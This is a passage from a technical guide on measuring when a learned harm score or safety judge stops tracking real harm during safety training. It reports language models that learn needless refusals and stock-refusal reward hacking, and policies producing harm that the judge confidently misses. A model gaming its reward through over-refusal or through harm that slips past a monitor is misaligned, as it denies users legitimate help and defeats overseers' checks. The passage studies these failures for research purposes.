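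The damage then appears as over-refusal and lost helpfulness, which the developer should plot beside the harm curve. Lee and colleagues' results show why. They trained two language models, each with two random seeds, using a safety judge's probability of harm as the penalty on harmful prompts. The table gives results before and after training. HarmBench contains harmful requests, while XSTest's safe prompts and OR-Bench-Hard are harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The last column gives how often another model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on ordinary instructions.

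| Policy | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Refusals, safe XSTest prompts | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 24.0% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, seed 1 | 5.3% | 10.0% | 47.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, seed 2 | 4.7% | 20.8% | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seed 1 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 25.6% | 22.7% |
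| Llama-3.1-8B, seed 2 | 15.3% | 7.2% | 15.7% | 34.1% |

The second Qwen policy refused more than three quarters of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, even though the reward penalized refusals on harmless prompts during training. The HarmBench results alone would have made training on Qwen look very successful. The Llama policies refused fewer OR-Bench-Hard prompts than before and still became less helpful, so refusals and helpfulness need to be measured separately.

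Splitting the harm rate in two shows how much of a reduction comes from refusals:

harm rate = share of prompts answered × harm rate among answers

Suppose the harm rate on a set of prompts falls from 20% to 5%, while the share of prompts the policy answers falls from 80% to 20%. The harm rate among answers is 25% both times, so the whole reduction came from refusing more. Training is meant to increase refusals on clearly harmful prompts, but on borderline prompts the increase may mean that the policy now refuses many people with legitimate questions. Whoever classifies the refusals should read the whole response, since some responses open with a refusal and then comply.

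A developer can also limit refusals when choosing a checkpoint. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) chose the checkpoint with the lowest score on a jailbreak benchmark among those that kept 95% of the original model's utility and answered at least 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. The stated reason for these conditions is that a policy that never responds would have a harm score of zero.

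A measured harm rate of zero can also result from drawing too few responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Drawing 10,000 random responses to each request increased the number of requests that produced at least one harmful response by a factor of 6 to 60. When the average harm rate is close to zero, plotting the share of prompts with at least one harmful response alongside it is useful. The number of responses per prompt must be the same at every checkpoint, because drawing more responses raises that share.

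### Counting needless refusals as reward hacking

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) included needless refusal in their measurements. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer benign questions about images and refuse risky ones. One training set had 415 benign and 234 risky questions, and another also had 260 ambiguous ones. The matching test sets had 320 and 512 questions.

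The simplest reward, called outcome-only, depended on the question's risk label and on whether the response contained a refusal phrase:

| Question | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

This reward favors refusal whenever the policy is unsure, even without ambiguous questions. If a question has probability p of being risky, refusing instead of answering changes the expected reward by 6p − 3(1 − p), which is positive once p exceeds one third. The reward also subtracts 0.01 per word, so if an answer is 90 words longer than a refusal, the threshold falls to about 23%.

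A second reward function, called answer-aware, lowered the score for refusing an ambiguous question from +2.0 to −0.2 and added points for words shared with a reference answer.

A much larger model with 235 billion parameters served as the gold measure. Its input was the image, the question, the risk label, the reference answer and the response to be judged. It marked a response as reward hacking if the response refused where the reference answered normally, was just a short stock refusal, was safe but much less helpful than the reference, or ignored the question. Correct refusals of risky questions did not count as hacking. The table gives the share of responses it marked as hacking.

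| Reward | Questions | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Benign and risky | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | Benign and risky | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Answer-aware | With ambiguous questions | 30.6% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Ambiguous questions also raised the rates under the outcome-only reward, to 48.1% for the smallest model and 39.3% for the next smallest. The same large model separately graded responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale of 0 to 10. Under the outcome-only reward without ambiguous questions, the smallest model's average grade fell by 0.98 while its reward rose. The largest model's average grade fell by 0.64, and 54.9% of its responses got worse.

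Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created new failures. Their evidence is that hacking was even more common among responses whose reward had risen than among all responses. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a response can count as hacking after training even if the earlier response to the same question was just as bad. The drop in grades is better evidence because it comes from comparing the earlier and later responses directly.

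The training algorithm also affected the hacking rate. In a stress test, the researchers gave the highest reward to one exact refusal sentence, whatever the question. Hacking rates were 48–53% with one common algorithm, GRPO, and 67–68% with another, RLOO.

These rewards were fixed rules, so the results don't show how often a learned cost model leads to needless refusals. The gold measure was also a model, with no large-scale human check. But the study shows that the gold measure has to penalize needless refusals to detect this kind of failure, because a policy that refused every question would have a harm rate of zero.

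### Separate curves for different prompts

The mix of training prompts affects how much reward hacking occurs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports more of it on prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data than on ordinary requests, counting excessive caution as one of its forms. When training used the two kinds of prompt equally, policies trained with a reward model designed to resist hacking won 64–70% of comparisons on red-team prompts against policies trained with a standard one, and lost 6–10%, depending on the language model. With two ordinary prompts for every red-team prompt, they won 54% and lost 13%. This fits the researchers' view that the standard reward model does less damage when training includes fewer red-team prompts. The study had no gold score and relied on GPT-4's verdicts.

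The mix of test prompts can even reverse a conclusion. In this invented example, training makes the policy worse on harmful prompts and better on borderline ones:

| Prompts | Gold harm rate, earlier checkpoint | Gold harm rate, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10% | 14% |
| Borderline | 12% | 6% |
| Benign | 0% | 0% |
| All, mixed 40:30:30 | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| All, mixed 60:20:20 | 8.4% | 9.6% |

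With 40% harmful prompts, harm appears to fall slightly. With 60%, it appears to rise. Only the separate curves show what happened.

KL divergence also depends on the mix of harmful and other prompts, because it is an average over prompts. If the policy has moved 20 nats on harmful prompts and 1 nat on the rest, the overall divergence is 8.6 nats when 40% of prompts are harmful and 12.4 nats when 60% are. The developer should therefore report KL separately for each group of prompts.

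The test prompts should also stay the same throughout. Dai and colleagues added red-teaming prompts between rounds because their policy had solved most of the earlier safety-related ones. This makes sense for training, but average costs from different rounds then can't be compared directly.

Harmful prompts should be split further by category, because the total can hide a rise in one kind of harm. In three of Lee and colleagues' training setups, all on Llama, the amount of harm that the judge confidently missed rose significantly only on medical and mental-health prompts. In one setup, it rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points on these prompts in the two runs, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on the rest. The finding needs a new test because the researchers chose this split after seeing the results, and the change on the health prompts was not significant when measured with their second reference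 judge.

Testing many categories separately produces false alarms. With 19 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 62% chance of at least one significant result when nothing has changed. Some of the 19 categories in *PKU-SafeRLHF* also overlap. For example, Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime. A developer can merge related categories into about eight groups before the experiment starts.

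### Reading the gap

The next table gives invented results for harmful prompts. Both harm rates are averages of calibrated probabilities.

| KL (nats) | Proxy harm rate | Gold harm rate | Difference (points) | Ratio of gold to proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 24% | 4 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 8% | 14% | 6 | 1.75 |
| 16 | 3% | 12% | 9 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 1% | 13% | 12 | 13.0 |

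The difference is the amount of harm the proxy misses. It grows fairly steadily, reaching 12 harmful responses per 100 at 25 nats.

The same results look much more dramatic as a ratio. The ratio more than triples between 16 and 25 nats because the proxy harm rate approaches zero, even though the gold harm rate barely changes. If the proxy rate at 25 nats were 0.5% instead of 1%, the ratio would double to 26, but the difference would rise by only half a percentage point. The ratio is useful for correcting a reported rate, but it is a poor guide to when the score stopped tracking real harm.

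The turning point depends only on the gold harm rate, which is lowest at a KL of 16 nats. A parabola in √KL through the last three points puts the minimum at about 17 nats. The evidence for a turn is weak, because distinguishing a 12% harm rate from 13% takes about 17,000 independent responses per checkpoint, by the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. With fewer responses, the results support a plateau but not a renewed rise.

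Comparing the changes between checkpoints shows when the proxy stopped being useful. From 0 to 4 nats, the proxy harm rate fell by 30 points and the gold rate by 26, so 87% of the apparent improvement was real. The real share was 83% from 4 to 9 nats, only 40% from 9 to 16, and zero after 16. A developer might reasonably stop at 9 nats if over-refusal was already rising, because continuing to 16 would remove only two more harmful responses in every 100.

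### A protocol for harm

The sizes below suit a policy of about seven billion parameters and are starting points, not established standards.

1. **Choose a reference policy that still produces harm.** Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmful and harmless responses. A policy that already refuses nearly everything starts at the floor.
2. **Set aside 3,000 test prompts.** Lee and colleagues' training mix of 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% general prompts gives 1,200, 900 and 900. The harmful prompts should include 150 from each of eight groups of categories.
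3. **Train the gold cost model on human harm labels.** *PKU-SafeRLHF* has 265,000 labeled responses. The gold model should be at least ten times the size of the proxy. As Coste and colleagues explain, the difference in size stands for the fact that human preferences are too complex for a proxy to capture fully.
4. **Collect 2,000 human labels for calibration.** Use one reference-policy response to each of 2,000 further prompts, in the same mix. Fit the gold model's map on 1,500 of them and check it on the other 500.
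5. **Train five proxies with different random seeds.** The gold model labels 50,000 pairs of reference-policy responses, marking which response is more harmful and whether each one is safe. Draw these labels at random from the gold model's probabilities, so that they contain realistic noise. Then fit each proxy's map on the same human labels as the gold model's, and freeze all the maps.
6. **Apply the pressure.** Start with best-of-n, which is cheap, then run reinforcement learning once against each proxy with the same algorithm and settings. Save checkpoints near 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats.
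7. **Score every checkpoint.** Draw four responses to each test prompt, with the same randomness as in training. For each group of prompts, record the KL divergence, both harm rates, the refusal rate, the harm rate among answers and the win rate against the reference policy.
8. **Audit the gold model.** Have people label 600 responses at the reference policy, at the checkpoint with the lowest gold harm rate and at the last checkpoint, using a stratified sample. If the gold model's probabilities no longer match the labels, correct the gold curve.

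The experiment also needs controls. One is a fixed refusal to every prompt, scored the same way as the policies. It shows where the floor is and whether both cost models treat a stock refusal as safe. Another is a training run that rewards helpfulness and ignores cost, which shows how much harm changes without any pressure on the harm score.

The last control is a run that trains directly against the gold model. If this policy refuses as many safe prompts as the proxy-trained policies do at a similar harm rate, the over-refusal comes from the training objective and a better proxy will not fix it. People have to judge harm in this run, because the gold model is no longer independent of the reward.

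With four responses to each of 1,200 harmful prompts and a correlation of 0.3 between responses to the same prompt, each checkpoint provides as much information as about 2,500 independent responses. That is enough to detect a rise in harm from 12% to about 15%. A single group of categories provides the equivalent of only about 316 independent responses, enough to detect a rise from 10% to about 18%, so a flat curve for one group is weak evidence that nothing changed.

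## Where proxy cost stops tracking harm in constrained training

Constrained training might protect against overoptimization because the Lagrange multiplier λ shrinks once a policy meets the cost limit, which weakens optimization against the cost model. If a developer knew the proxy cost at which real harm stops falling, setting the limit there might keep training from pushing the proxy cost lower. Researchers have tried this with general rewards, with mixed results. Whether it could work for harm depends on what a cost limit guarantees.

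### What a cost limit guarantees

At best, constrained training produces a policy whose average proxy cost on the training prompts is at or below the limit, and even this is approximate. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) points out that the theory covers only the average of the policies and multipliers over a run, while developers use the final policy. Safe RLHF also updates λ using a moving average of recent costs, so λ lags when the cost changes suddenly.

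The limit applies only to the average cost, so safe responses can offset harmful ones. If the cost model scores 95 of 100 responses at −4 and the other five at +10, the average is −3.3. That meets the limit of −3 used in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, even though the model classifies five of the responses as harmful.

It is easy to work out how much flagged harm a limit allows. If harmful responses cost h, safe ones cost −s and the limit is −L, then the harmful share p must satisfy:

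p·h − (1 − p)·s ≤ −L, which gives p ≤ (s − L) / (s + h)

Suppose safe responses cost −4, harmful responses cost +10, and the average cost must be at most −3. Up to 7% of responses can then be harmful, or 20% if harmful responses cost only +1. If training lowers the cost of safe responses to −6 without making anyone safer, these shares rise to 19% and 43%, respectively. A policy can therefore become more harmful while staying within its limit, by lowering the cost of responses that were already safe. This can happen even if the cost model makes no mistakes.

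### Holding a reward at its turning point

Moskovitz and colleagues tried to stop each reward at the value where it is no longer useful, which they call its proxy point. They measure this turning point on the proxy's own scale instead of in KL.

The policy was GPT-2, trained to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Its rewards were two automatic scores, neither of which measures harm. METEOR measures how closely the generated line matches the one in the original conversation, counting shared words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier finds the same purpose in both lines, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

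The gold measure was an average of six other text statistics, three for overlap with the original line and three for diversity. The researchers chose it because it rises and then falls as either reward increases, not to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether training can make use of a turning point, but not how often rewards have one.

To find the proxy points, the researchers trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty and with five random seeds. They then plotted the gold score against both rewards and fitted a smooth surface to the data. The surface's highest point did not match the pair of proxy points from the separate runs. Training on METEOR alone also changes the intent score, so the METEOR value at which the gold score peaks depends on the intent score.

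Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this shift to correlation between the rewards. They did not vary the correlation, so the experiment shows that the best thresholds depend on both rewards together, but not how far a given correlation moves them. The peak is also a prediction from the fitted surface, and no single run reached it. A cost model's turning point could shift in the same way, so one found in a run that only lowers cost may be in the wrong place once training also rewards helpfulness.

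The researchers then compared several ways of using the proxy points:

| Method | What training maximizes | What it requires of each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A fixed weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty | Nothing |
| All-PPO | The same sum, with a limit on KL | At or below its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting policy | At or above its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting policy | Equal to its proxy point |

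In ξ-PPO, the multipliers can be negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it goes past its proxy point. In Safe RLHF, λ is always positive, so training can reduce the pressure toward lower cost but never reverse it.

ξ-PPO and μ-PPO reached the highest gold scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison with PPO was reasonably fair, since the researchers chose PPO's weights from 10 tuning runs, as many as they used to find the proxy points. All-PPO did less well, which they put down to unstable optimization. When they trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, the gold score of ξ-PPO was more stable.

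Setting the thresholds 10% lower or higher made the gold score worse. With lower thresholds, the score rose faster at first but leveled off at a lower value. With higher thresholds, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Thresholds from the fitted surface worked better than those from the separate runs.

Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for thresholds within a single run by repeatedly measuring the gold score and moving the thresholds toward better values. This took much less computation and still gave good results. But it makes the gold measure part of training, so the final evaluation would need a different measure.

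### When the proxy stays still and the gold score moves

In a later replication, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* applied ξ-PPO to a seven-billion-parameter policy with one learned reward model, again for general preferences and not harm, and got a less encouraging result.

The researchers trained policies without a KL penalty several times and recorded the proxy reward at which the gold reward began to fall in each run. They took the most conservative of these values as the threshold and trained a policy to hold its proxy reward there. The proxy reward stayed near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. They concluded that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins.

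A likely reason is that many policies share the same proxy score. The threshold is the score at which one unconstrained run began to go wrong. A constrained run can reach the same score with different responses and keep changing them while the score stays the same.

The result is an imperfect test of the original method. ξ-PPO was a baseline for a competing method, and the researchers changed how it bounds the multipliers because the original version adjusted them too slowly in their shorter runs. Training was also unstable, and response lengths varied unpredictably. Some of the drift in gold reward may come from this instability rather than from the use of a threshold. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that harm stays constant when the proxy cost does.

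### What Safe RLHF's results show

Dai and colleagues trained against a learned harm score, and their results are the best-known evidence that constrained training reduces harm. They ran three rounds of training, each with new human labels, a new reward model and a new cost model.

The table gives each cost model's accuracy on its own test data. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the more harmful response the higher cost. Classification accuracy is the share of responses the model scores on the correct side of zero. The last row shows a cost model that the researchers trained on a balanced mix of data from all three rounds and used only for evaluation.

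| Cost model | Cost limit in training | Ranking accuracy | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Round 2 | −3 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| Round 3 | −3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| All rounds | – | 70.4% | 85.8% |

Ranking accuracy hardly changed between rounds, unlike classification accuracy. This difference matters for constrained training because λ depends on where costs lie relative to the limit. A cost model can rank responses as well as before and still give a wrong estimate of how far the policy is from its limit.

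On the evaluation prompts, human labelers judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In pairwise comparisons, people also preferred the final model on harmlessness by 238 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

Dai and colleagues also compared constrained training with fixed penalties. They trained policies to maximize reward minus ν times cost, with the weight ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Training with the lowest two or highest three weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4's comparisons with the starting model.

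The paper describes the extreme weights as over-optimizing one objective, but "over-optimizing" here means a poor trade-off between objectives, not that the cost model stopped tracking harm. The seven runs put very different amounts of pressure on the cost model, so they could have been used to test whether it kept tracking harm. That would have required human harm labels for each run, plotted against the run's proxy cost.

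Plots of the multiplier λ and the moving average of cost during the first round show that λ falls once the policy satisfies the constraint. Both curves are based on the cost model's scores, so they would look the same if the policy had learned to produce harm that the cost model misses.

The results cannot show whether proxy cost stopped tracking harm during training, because they include no gold curve within any round. If harm in the third round had fallen to 1% halfway through and then risen to 2.45%, the published figures would be the same. Comparing the rounds doesn't help either, since the cost model, the prompts and the starting policy all changed between them. The reference policy changed too, so the KL penalty in each round measured only how far the policy had moved since the previous round.

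Retraining the cost model on the latest policy's responses is also a way to prevent overoptimization, so the fall to 2.45% is good evidence for the whole procedure, including the new labels in each round. It is much weaker evidence that limiting the score from a single, fixed cost model is enough.

### Penalizing each harmful response

Counting only positive costs is one way to stop safe responses from offsetting harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of +5, so the average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

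The paper's method, RePO, replaces the average cost with the average of max(C, 0). A cost of −10 then counts as zero, and the average in the example becomes +2.5. Since no term can be negative, the average is zero only if no response has a positive cost.

In each training batch, RePO uses the helpfulness reward alone to update the policy on responses with costs of zero or less. For responses with positive costs, it subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and divides the result by 1 + λ to keep the update a reasonable size.

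Peng and colleagues compared the two kinds of constraint on a policy whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the ordinary average constraint did not make the policy safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

RePO also removes the incentive to lower the cost of safe responses from −4 to −6, an incentive that puts pressure on the cost model without preventing harm. But in RePO's mathematical formulation, the multiplier λ never decreases. It grows as long as any response has a positive cost, and it can't shrink because the average of max(C, 0) is never negative. The policy may then come under great pressure to bring the cost of its last few flagged responses below zero, by making them either harmless or harmful in a way that the cost model misses. Once a harmful response has a negative cost, RePO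 optimizes it purely for helpfulness.

A developer can also strengthen the limit by requiring statistical confidence that the policy meets it, which protects against accepting a policy that passes by luck. The developer trains against a stricter limit than the real one, then scores responses to held-out prompts and accepts the policy only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is below the real limit.

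The guarantee still applies only to the learned cost. In the earlier policy, 95% of responses have a cost of −4 and 5% have a cost of +10, which gives a standard deviation of 3.05. With 1,000 held-out responses, the standard error is about 0.10 and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the mean cost is −3.14. The policy therefore passes a limit of −3 with high confidence, even though 5% of its responses are harmful. If human labelers marked 50 of 1,000 responses harmful, the same test would give an upper bound of about 6.1% on the harm rate. This guarantee would cover harm as the labelers judge it, at least for prompts like those in the sample.

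### The case against Safe RLHF's cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the cost model is the weak point, because it reacts to alarming words regardless of context. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model gives this response a cost of 0.80, where costs above zero count as unsafe. It gives a cost of 0.70 to another response that refuses to help someone get into government databases and calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

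Both examples are false alarms. In constrained training, these raise the average cost, keep λ high and train the policy to avoid certain words or topics. They make the policy less helpful, but they aren't evidence that it can produce harmful responses that the cost model misses.

The paper's human check gives some evidence on both kinds of error. Its replacement cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe. The researchers generated responses to 1,000 prompts with a Safe RLHF policy and with their own policy, scored the responses with both cost models, and had experts review them.

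| Responses from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Harmful among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF policy | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF policy | Replacement | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| New policy | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| New policy | Replacement | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The old cost model was far too strict on these prompts. The replacement passed 714 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses that experts confirmed as safe, while the old model passed only 86, so the old model must have rejected at least 628 safe responses. The replacement is much better in this respect, but it also passed more harmful responses, 72 compared with 8. The harmful share of passed responses was about the same for both models.

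The old cost model surprisingly rejected 906 of 1,000 responses from a policy trained to satisfy a Safe RLHF cost model. In Dai and colleagues' own plots, which used the cost model from all three rounds, most of the final policy's responses fall on the safe side. Different prompts may explain the difference, and it would be unwise to treat 906 in 1,000 as the cost model's usual rejection rate.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to overoptimization because the new policy trained against the replacement cost model. At least 5.6% of its responses were harmful and still passed, compared with 7.2% for the Safe RLHF policy, which did not train against the replacement. There is no sign here that training increased missed harm, but these are two different policies. A proper test would compare the new policy with its own starting point.

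The paper's results on 120 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, are less informative because the judge was the same replacement cost model that the new policy had trained against. It classified 106 of the new policy's responses as safe, compared with 22 of the Safe RLHF policy's. In human comparisons on a different set of 1,172 prompts, the new policy's win rate on harmlessness was 59%.

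#### Does the pairwise term override the safety labels?

The paper also makes a mathematical argument. For K responses to a prompt, there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs but only K safety labels, so comparisons should eventually outweigh labels. In its example, one very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and a slightly less safe one has a cost of C. Both have safe labels. With N comparisons and K labels, the best value of C satisfies:

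K · σ(C) = N · σ(−0.9 − C)

The left side is the downward pull of the safety labels, and the right side is the upward push of the comparisons. With five responses there are ten pairs, so N = 2K and the solution is about C = +0.1, which means the loss has put a safe response on the unsafe side of zero.

This doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. Their loss adds the classification terms for both responses to every pair, so a response that appears in four pairs has its label counted four times. The labels grow in number along with the comparisons. In the example, N and K are then equal, and the equation becomes:

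σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), so C = −0.45

The response stays on the safe side, and this result holds more generally. At C = 0, each label pulls the cost down with a strength of 0.5, while a comparison with a negative-cost response pushes it up with a strength of less than 0.5 (0.29 if the other cost is −0.9). The net pull is therefore downward however many such comparisons there are.

The critique would be correct for code that counted each label only once, because two comparisons with a response at −0.9 would then be enough to push a safe response above zero. The argument also treats each cost as a number training can set freely. A real cost model computes every cost with the same network weights, so it can misclassify safe responses for other reasons, and the paper's examples suggest it does.

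A second calculation in the paper has errors. It takes a safe response with a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one with a cost of 2.609, so the two are ranked correctly, and reports a pairwise loss of 11.736 and a full Safe RLHF loss of 12.212. With these costs, the formulas as printed give 3.55 and 3.96.

Even those values are too high, because the paper appears to reverse the roles in the pair. It treats the safe response as the winner, whereas in Safe RLHF's harm data the winner is the more harmful response. With the roles corrected, the losses are:

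| Loss | As printed | Recalculated with the paper's roles | With Safe RLHF's roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise term only | 11.736 | 3.55 | 0.03 |
| Full loss | 12.212 | 3.96 | 0.44 |

The pairwise penalty is almost zero for a cost model that has ordered the responses correctly, contrary to the paper's conclusion that the loss penalizes such a model heavily. Most of the remaining loss is the 0.34 from the safe response's label, which pushes that response's cost further down.

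Dai and colleagues also tested a cost signal from a safety classifier alone, without comparisons. It reduced harm much less effectively than their combined loss. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports good results with such a classifier, but it also changed the training data and the optimization method, so comparing the two papers doesn't show which kind of cost model is better.

#### What the certificate covers

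*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty:

maximize average reward − λ · max(average cost − limit, 0)

According to its theorem, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible absolute reward. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, λ would need to be at least 100. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward. But the theorem allows rewards as low as −R, and in that case λ would need to be at least 2R/ε.

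Unlike RePO, this penalty applies to the average cost, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones. The certificate removes the need to tune a multiplier during training, but it is based on the learned cost, so a harmful response that the cost model scores as safe satisfies it as well as a harmless one does.

### How to test a constrained run

The limit sweep described earlier plots the gold harm rate against the proxy cost each run reached, and can show where harm stops falling. All runs should use the same frozen cost model, reward model, starting policy and prompts, with at least three random seeds for each limit.

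It is worth dividing the harm in each run into two parts. Flagged harm consists of harmful responses with a positive cost, which the policy can still produce because the limit applies only to the average. Missed harm consists of harmful responses with a cost of zero or less. Here are invented results for harmful prompts, as shares of all responses:

| Limit | Proxy cost reached | Gold harm rate | Flagged harm | Missed harm |
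|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1.9 | 45% | 43% | 2% |
| 0 | 0.0 | 24% | 21% | 3% |
| −2 | −2.1 | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| −4 | −3.9 | 8% | 2% | 6% |
| −6 | −6.0 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 9% |

Lowering the limit from 0 to −2 reduces real harm by 13 percentage points. Lowering it from −2 to −4 reduces real harm by only three points, because flagged harm falls by five points while missed harm rises by two. At −6, real harm is higher than at −4.

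At a limit of −2, most of the remaining harm has a positive cost, so a penalty on each harmful response, as in RePO, could reduce it. At −6, there is almost no harm with a positive cost left to penalize, so reducing harm further would require a better cost model.

The division also makes the change easier to detect. Distinguishing total harm rates of 8% and 9.5% takes about 5,600 independent responses per run, while distinguishing missed harm rates of 6% and 9% takes about 1,200. Missed harm can also rise while total harm is still falling, so it gives an earlier warning.

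The developer should then continue one or two of the runs for several times their original length. If the gold harm rate changes while the proxy cost stays at the limit, this is the same drift that the replication of ξ-PPO found with general rewards. The plot should show such a run as a vertical range of harm rates at one proxy cost, since the limit would have accepted many checkpoints besides the last one.

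## Tracking missed harm while a safety judge serves as the reward

Many developers now use an existing safety judge, such as a guard classifier or a moderation service, instead of training their own cost model. The judge's verdict on each response serves as the reward. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used the harm score from a moderation service, and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used WildGuard. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) used Qwen3Guard, a guard classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a judge that scores responses to both harmful and harmless tasks and takes earlier turns of the conversation into account.

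The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) includes a case where two judges gave very different estimates of the harm remaining after training. The Qwen team first trained a four-billion-parameter policy with a reward of 1 for responses that Qwen3Guard rated safe and 0 for the rest. The policy's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A second reward, which also scored helpfulness and penalized refusals, avoided this increase. The team evaluated the results with two other judges instead of Qwen3Guard. WildGuard rated 98.1% of the second policy's responses safe, up from 64.7% before training, and a much larger Qwen model rated 86.5% safe, up from 47.5%. Both sets of ratings improved greatly, but they imply remaining harm of 1.9% by WildGuard's ratings and 13.5% by the larger Qwen model's.

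In November 2026, Lee and colleagues published the most detailed measurements so far of the harm a safety judge misses while a policy trains against it.

### Why the judge's own verdicts are not enough

When a judge serves as the reward, its verdicts don't show its own mistakes, just as a cost model's scores don't. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) showed this with mathematics problems, where the right answers are known. A stronger model checked a small model's answers, and the small model trained on corrected versions of the rejected answers. The error rate measured by the checker stayed near 3% in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The experiment had only one training seed, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

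In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general limit on monitoring. If a judge accepts every good response and some bad ones, the prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients of a training run would be identical whichever accepted responses were bad. No monitor can therefore detect the bad ones from this record alone, so a developer needs outside labels for at least some accepted responses.

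As with a cost model, testing a judge before training does not reliably predict what a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often seven judges of mathematical answers accepted various kinds of worthless answer, then trained policies against them. The kind a judge accepted most often was the first to spread in only six of the 12 main runs where a policy exploited its judge. Which kind spread first also depended on how often the starting policy produced each one.

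### Confident misses

The commercial judge in Lee and colleagues' study is called Jev. If p is the probability of harm that it gives a response, its confidence is:

c = max(p, 1 − p)

A response with p = 0.02 and one with p = 0.98 both have a confidence of 0.98. Developers can save money by accepting confident verdicts and sending only uncertain ones to a stronger judge, called the delegate. Lee and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.93, so the delegate would judge responses with p between 0.07 and 0.93. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on general preference benchmarks. On one of them, only 1.8% of Jev's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong.

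A confident miss is a harmful response that the judge labels safe with confidence above the threshold. The delegate never receives these responses, so a better delegate cannot catch them.

A low error rate among confident verdicts can hide a lot of missed harm. Jev's only confident errors on the 1,609 test responses were the 30 misses mentioned earlier. It was confident about roughly 1,300 responses, so only about 2.3% of its confident verdicts were wrong, even though it missed 11.2% of the harm. A threshold of 0.99 would have cut this to 1.9%, but the delegate would have had to judge 63% of all responses.

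### The share and the amount of missed harm

To follow confident misses through training, Lee and colleagues used two measures, both restricted to harmful prompts:

share of missed harm = confident misses / harmful responses

amount of missed harm = confident misses / all responses

The paper calls the two rates the gate-pass rate and the passed-harm rate. A reference judge that is not used in the reward decides which responses are harmful. The split is similar to the one between flagged and missed harm in constrained training, except that the cutoff is a confidence threshold instead of a cost of zero.

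In this invented example, the two measures move in opposite directions:

| | Responses | Harmful | Confident misses | Share of missed harm | Amount of missed harm |
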